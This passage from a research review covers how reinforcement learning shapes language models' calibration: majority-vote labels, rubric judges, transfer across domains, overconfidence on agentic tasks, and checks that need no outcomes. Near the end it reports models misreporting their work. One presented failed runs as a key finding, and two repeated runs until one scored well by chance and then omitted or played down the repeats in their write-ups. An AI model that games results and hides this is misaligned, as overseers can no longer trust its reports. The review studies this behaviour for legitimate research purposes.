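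The two accounts are compatible. Wilson and colleagues studied individual updates and training runs of about 20 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable runs lasted about 1,000 steps and went through the data several times. Wilson and colleagues also found that, over nine steps, errors accumulated slightly faster than expected by chance, and they expect majority votes to fail where mistakes are widely shared or the same questions are used repeatedly.

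Even the short runs showed sharpening. On MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single answer by 24 points, but raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.5 points, from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training with correct labels brought the vote's accuracy to 84.5%. On the training questions, the gap between the average majority-vote reward and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 with majority-vote training, but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 with correct labels. Agreement therefore rose faster than correctness under majority-vote training, although this gap is not a measure of calibration.

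How much training on majority votes helps again depends on the model. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, trained models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over eight benchmarks. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 44.9% to 50.2% with majority votes and to 53.5% with correct labels. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 27.3% to only 27.8% with majority votes, but to 31.5% with correct labels.

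Du and colleagues' own method favors answers that remain common when the model is temporarily discouraged from giving its usual one. Suppose answer A has 50% of the votes normally and 10% afterward, while answer B has 30% and 40%. The method scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its two shares, which is 0.17 for A and 0.34 for B, so B becomes the label. The method raised the Llama model's average accuracy to 31.4%. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, instead reward answers that the intermediate reasoning steps consistently point toward. Both teams report accuracy, so it is unknown whether these methods slow the growth of false confidence.

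A small amount of outside checking may be more reliable. In Gupta and Joshi's review, using a formal proof checker to test the majority answer gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 35.6% for correct labels. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random.

### Rubrics and judges for open-ended work

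A medical explanation or an essay has no single answer to match or vote on. Developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions when to seek urgent care", and have a language model judge which ones a reply meets. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met.

The noisy-grader formula applies to each criterion if the judge's errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak judge that wrongly credited 19.8% of unmet science criteria and missed 4.4% of met ones. A model trained to predict its verdicts would give a probability of 43% when the true chance of meeting a criterion was 30%, and 88% when it was 90%. But the errors changed during training. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the reply didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%.

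A better judge fixes only part of the problem, because the rubric may omit what matters. With a strong judge, the share of false credits did not grow in this way. But judges comparing replies without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's reply on 78.4% of prompts. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated about meeting the criteria but overconfident that its advice was good.

Studies of rubric rewards mostly report scores. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that splitting broad criteria into more specific ones increased Qwen3-4B's reward by up to 160% and improved its results on two separate benchmarks. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small training run raised the average rubric score from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, but the score then declined. A check with a different judge was inconclusive. Neither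 result shows whether the trained models could distinguish their good replies from their bad ones.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measures the judge's calibration, but evaluates the trained model only by its accuracy against reference answers. Its method fits the judge's probabilities to a set of labeled answers, then uses the fitted probabilities as rewards. The researchers compare judges by Brier score and logarithmic loss. They also report ECE but don't base the comparison on it.

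A calibrated judge could in principle also support a confidence reward. If the judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, the Brier penalty can use 0.7 as its target instead of a pass or fail. However, the judge would have to be calibrated for every kind of answer that the model can tell apart. If long and short answers were equally common, and the judge rated long ones 10 percentage points too high and short ones 10 points too low, its average rating would be correct. But the model would learn to be overconfident in long answers and underconfident in short ones, and could earn more reward by writing longer answers.

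## Whether calibration carries over to domains with little feedback

Developers can't train a model on the outcomes of long-range strategy, because there are too few outcomes and most are known only years later. For such questions, the model has to rely on calibration it learned elsewhere, perhaps from mathematics problems or trivia. Hogarth and colleagues described this kind of mismatch between the setting where a judgment is learned and the setting where it is used, and training on more mathematics problems won't remove it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training sessions showed that people's calibration carries over only in part to other tasks.

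### A habit of assessing uncertainty or a learned average

A confidence reward could teach a model a general habit of assessing uncertainty, such as looking for doubtful steps in its solution and lowering its confidence when it finds them. Or it could teach the model only its average success rate on the training questions. Either can produce a low ECE in the training domain.

Suppose that half of a model's training answers contain a doubtful step and are right 30% of the time, while the other half contain none and are right 90% of the time. A model that has learned only the average accuracy assigns 60% confidence to every answer. A model that has learned to check for doubtful steps assigns 30% to answers that contain one and 90% to the rest. The table shows how these two models compare on harder questions.

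| Questions | Accuracy | Learned average: ECE, AUROC | Habit: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 60% | 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.81 |
| Harder: 90% of answers contain a doubtful step | 36% | 0.24, 0.50 | 0, 0.62 |
| Harder still: those answers are also right only 10% of the time | 18% | 0.42, 0.50 | 0.18, 0.74 |

A model trained with outcome feedback may learn to report its average accuracy on the training questions, which becomes misleading as soon as the difficulty changes. It may instead learn to lower its confidence when a step in its reasoning is doubtful. This habit carries over to a new domain as long as a doubtful step signals the same chance of error there. If doubtful steps lead to errors more often in the new domain, the model is overconfident, but its confidence still helps a user choose which answers to check.

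A model that claims 100% confidence and is right half the time can cut its ECE from 0.50 to 0.10 by stating 60% for everything. This may explain part of Chandak and colleagues' gains on unrelated questions. The same change would not improve AUROC, so AUROC on new tasks is better evidence of a habit than ECE.

### RLCR and classifiers on new kinds of task

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA-trained models on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and two levels of mathematics. They tested their mathematics-trained models on five datasets outside mathematics. The arrows in the table go from the training domain to the average over the new datasets.

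| Training data | Method | Accuracy on new datasets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 53.9% | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.37 → 0.46 |
| | RLVR with classifier (logarithmic loss) | 53.9% | 0.66 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| | RLVR with classifier (squared error) | 53.9% | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.09 → 0.33 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.03 → 0.21 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 52.5% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.26 → 0.49 |
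| | RLVR with classifier (logarithmic loss) | 52.5% | 0.78 → 0.55 | 0.10 → 0.33 |
| | RLVR with classifier (squared error) | 52.5% | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.10 → 0.27 |
| | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.25 |
| | RLCR after imitation stage | 43.8% | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.08 → 0.18 |

A model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA separated right from wrong answers almost as well on the new datasets as on HotpotQA. It could not have done this if it had only learned its average success rate. But ECE rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the new datasets, so the stated percentages no longer matched the success rates. This resembles the last row of the invented example. An ECE of 0.21 is still about half the untrained model's 0.40.

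Calibration did not transfer perfectly from HotpotQA to the new datasets, even though the Brier score was 0.21 on both. Some of the new datasets are probably very easy or very hard for the model, and such questions allow lower Brier scores. For example, a model that gets 10% of its answers right and states 10% confidence in each one scores 0.09.

The classifiers lost more of their discrimination. The AUROC of those trained on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.55 and 0.57, not far above chance, so they had probably learned what a bad mathematics solution looks like. However, RLCR's ECE was only 0.02 to 0.03 lower than that of the better classifier.

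The imitation stage before RLCR gave the best calibration after mathematics training, but it reduced accuracy on the new datasets to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. A developer who chose among these models by ECE alone would therefore pick the least accurate one. Damani and colleagues suspect that imitation made the model forget some of what it knew.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR carried over better than the classifiers: the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy improves during training, and one network produces both the answer and the confidence. In their experiments, the written reasoning had a modest effect. Without it, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an ECE of 0.26 on the new datasets, still far below RLVR's 0.46.

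*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) supports the explanation based on changing accuracy. Its method, CoCal, trains a separate confidence model on answers from several stages of the main model's training. CoCal's advantage over a calibrator called PostCal grew when the test moved from mathematics to factual questions, which the paper attributes to the wider range of answers CoCal was trained on. The result also suggests that good transfer doesn't require the same network to answer questions and estimate confidence. CoCal also worked across stages, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.12 when it was trained on answers from one stage and tested on answers from another.

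### Transfer between mathematics, facts and medicine

Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA, where it got very few answers right. If it had carried over its success rate from mathematics, it would probably have been badly overconfident. Instead, its calibration was much better than before training and comparable to that of much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. This is further evidence that what carries over is a habit rather than a success rate. The model's discrimination also held up well, so a general drop in confidence can't explain the whole result. The critic network's confidence carried over less well.

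*CALIBER* (2026) reports a similar but incomplete transfer. Its models learned from mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Their calibration improved consistently on science questions (GPQA) and trivia (TriviaQA), but some miscalibration remained. Competing methods sometimes separated right from wrong answers slightly better.

Another test for a learned average is whether a model's average confidence rises and falls with its accuracy across tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured this for DCPO, the method that rewards the answer and the confidence separately. The rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.62 across mathematical tasks and 0.55 across general reasoning tasks. Adding a supervised stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning raised the correlation to 0.98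 for mathematics but only to 0.64 for general reasoning.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) trained models to spread their confidence over several possible answers. Training on HotpotQA improved their confidence estimates on medical cases, but training on medical cases did not help on HotpotQA. The paper suggests that this is because the two tasks require reasoning of different complexity. If so, the training domain closest to medicine in subject matter may not be the best one for improving calibration on medical questions.

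Probes of a model's activations have transferred less well. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one domain and tested them on another. The gains carried over between datasets that require similar reasoning, but inconsistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics. The paper concludes that the activations don't seem to contain a universal signal of confidence.

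Corrections applied after training are the clearest example of an average adjustment carrying over from one domain to another. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) used Platt scaling, which passes each confidence through a fitted S-shaped curve. It fitted a curve on each of three datasets and applied each curve to all three. A curve from another dataset sometimes worked better than the dataset's own, but only if the model was overconfident on both datasets or underconfident on both. For example, lowering every confidence by 20 points helps where a model is 30 points overconfident, but leaves it 30 points underconfident where it was already underconfident by 10. A developer doesn't know which case applies without outcomes from the new domain.

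Harmful habits can carry over as well: Tülu 3 abstained less on AbstentionBench after RLVR.

### Long tasks

Models now carry out tasks with many steps, and each attempt may be judged only once, at the end. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how well leading models predict their success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. One copy of a model wrote the solution. A second copy, which could read the code but not change it, estimated the chance of success before the attempt and again after seeing the solution. In a variant, the second copy had to look for bugs before giving its later estimate.

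| Model | Success rate | Average estimate after seeing the solution | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after seeing the solution | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were overconfident by 34 to 55 points. Their estimates were slightly less informative after they had seen the solution than before the attempt. With only 100 tasks, these differences in AUROC could be due to chance. If they are real, a plausible-looking solution may lead the models to give less weight to the task's difficulty. These figures date from February 2026, and newer models have since replaced all three.

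Looking for bugs reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24. Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the models were judging each solution better or had just become less confident overall. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for solutions that worked and 12 for those that failed, so it had only become less confident. Platt scaling reduced ECE more, to 0.01. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working solutions and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. This suggests better judgment, although neither difference was statistically significant.

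A model's average estimate can move closer to the actual success rate while its individual estimates become worse at distinguishing successes from failures. When a copy of Claude judged attempts in progress, its average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, when the actual success rate was 27%. Over the same period, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, and its confidence dropped almost equally for attempts that later succeeded and those that failed.

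Models are similarly overconfident during long web searches. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through these tasks, models stated 77% confidence on average but succeeded 31% of the time, with an ECE of 0.46. Their confidence predicted success only weakly until near the end, too late for a warning to save much effort. The pattern was the same for three ways of asking for confidence.

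Training can improve these early estimates when outcomes are available. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks. At every step, the model estimated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed, and a Brier reward scored that estimate against the final result. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no drop in the success rate. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10.

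Hathidara also found that the model's confidence at the first step predicted which tasks it was likely to fail, but distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task much less well. The model had therefore learned more than a single average, but what it had learned was closer to a success rate for each kind of task than to a way of detecting that an attempt is going wrong. In related experiments on recorded attempts, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, about as good as the trained confidence. A high AUROC pooled over all steps may therefore reflect little more than the fact that short attempts tend to succeed.

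These household results come from the environment used in training, so they don't show transfer. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested transfer by training a calibrator on seven sets of questions and applying it to GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants. The better of two versions had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, compared with 0.142 for the same version trained directly on GAIA. When a domain has few outcomes, varied data from other domains may therefore improve calibration more than the domain's own data. Transfer worked best between tasks that require similar thinking, which is less encouraging for strategy or open-ended research.

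### Checks that need no outcomes

Developers can check a model's estimates for contradictions even without knowing the outcomes. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. The true probabilities add up to 100%, so the two estimates must be wrong by at least 20 points in total. Lowering each by 10 points, to 60% and 40%, reduces the sum of their squared errors from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't.

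The same reasoning applies to related questions. An event can't be more likely to happen by June than by December of the same year, and two events can't be more likely to both happen than either one is to happen.

Damani and colleagues used a check of this kind. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA and higher on other kinds of question, where they were still closer to 100% than RLVR's. The check revealed overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks without needing to know the correct answers.

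Rephrasing a question is another test. If a model gives 80% for one wording and 50% for another with the same meaning, at least one estimate is off by 15 points or more. Xu and colleagues list sensitivity to small input changes as a weakness of forecasting systems built on language models.

A model can pass all these tests and still be wrong. One that gives every new drug a 90% chance of approval and a 10% chance of rejection is coherent, even if regulators approve only 30%. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model usually gave similar confidences when it analyzed the same answer several times, yet its ECE on new datasets was 0.21. Different models can also agree with each other and be wrong. Before the software tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

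Expert judgment can detect errors that coherence checks miss. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes a project to predict judgments that require long research, such as whether a politician's claim is true. Because a single judgment might take five hours, the project collected many quick judgments and fewer slow ones, and treated the quick ones as noisy labels.

A small sample of slow judgments can also test calibration directly. If experts check 40 answers that a model gave with 80% confidence, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 6 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect overconfidence of 25 points but not of 5. At five hours per answer, the checking takes 200 hours.

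Quick judgments can extend a small sample of slow expert judgments. Suppose 70% of 1,000 answers are rated right in quick judgments. Experts also judge 40 of those answers slowly, and the share they rate right is 15 percentage points lower than the share rated right in the quick judgments of the same 40. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 55%. But this estimate measures agreement with experts, who may share a mistake, so it is weaker evidence of calibration in domains where experts themselves get poor feedback.

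### Self-assessment in research work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested newer models on open-ended work that gives little clear feedback. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on tasks from its own work. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A model that can't recognize better work is unlikely to know how good its own is, although the test compared preferences rather than stated probabilities.

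Models' bias toward their own solutions explains only part of their overconfidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than another model family's, while Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about their own solutions and about another family's.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a model clearly misjudging its own work in an earlier round of Epoch's tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. In general, models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that depend on judgment.

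That pattern is consistent with poor feedback in training leading to poor self-assessment, but Epoch's tests don't identify feedback as the cause, because open-ended tasks also tend to be harder, require more context and have less definite standards. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to train the same model on the same tasks with good and poor feedback.

Some misleading reports have a different cause. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a new training technique. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their transcripts show they recognized that this would inflate the results, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol's left them out. In this case, the models' reasoning was more accurate than their reports.
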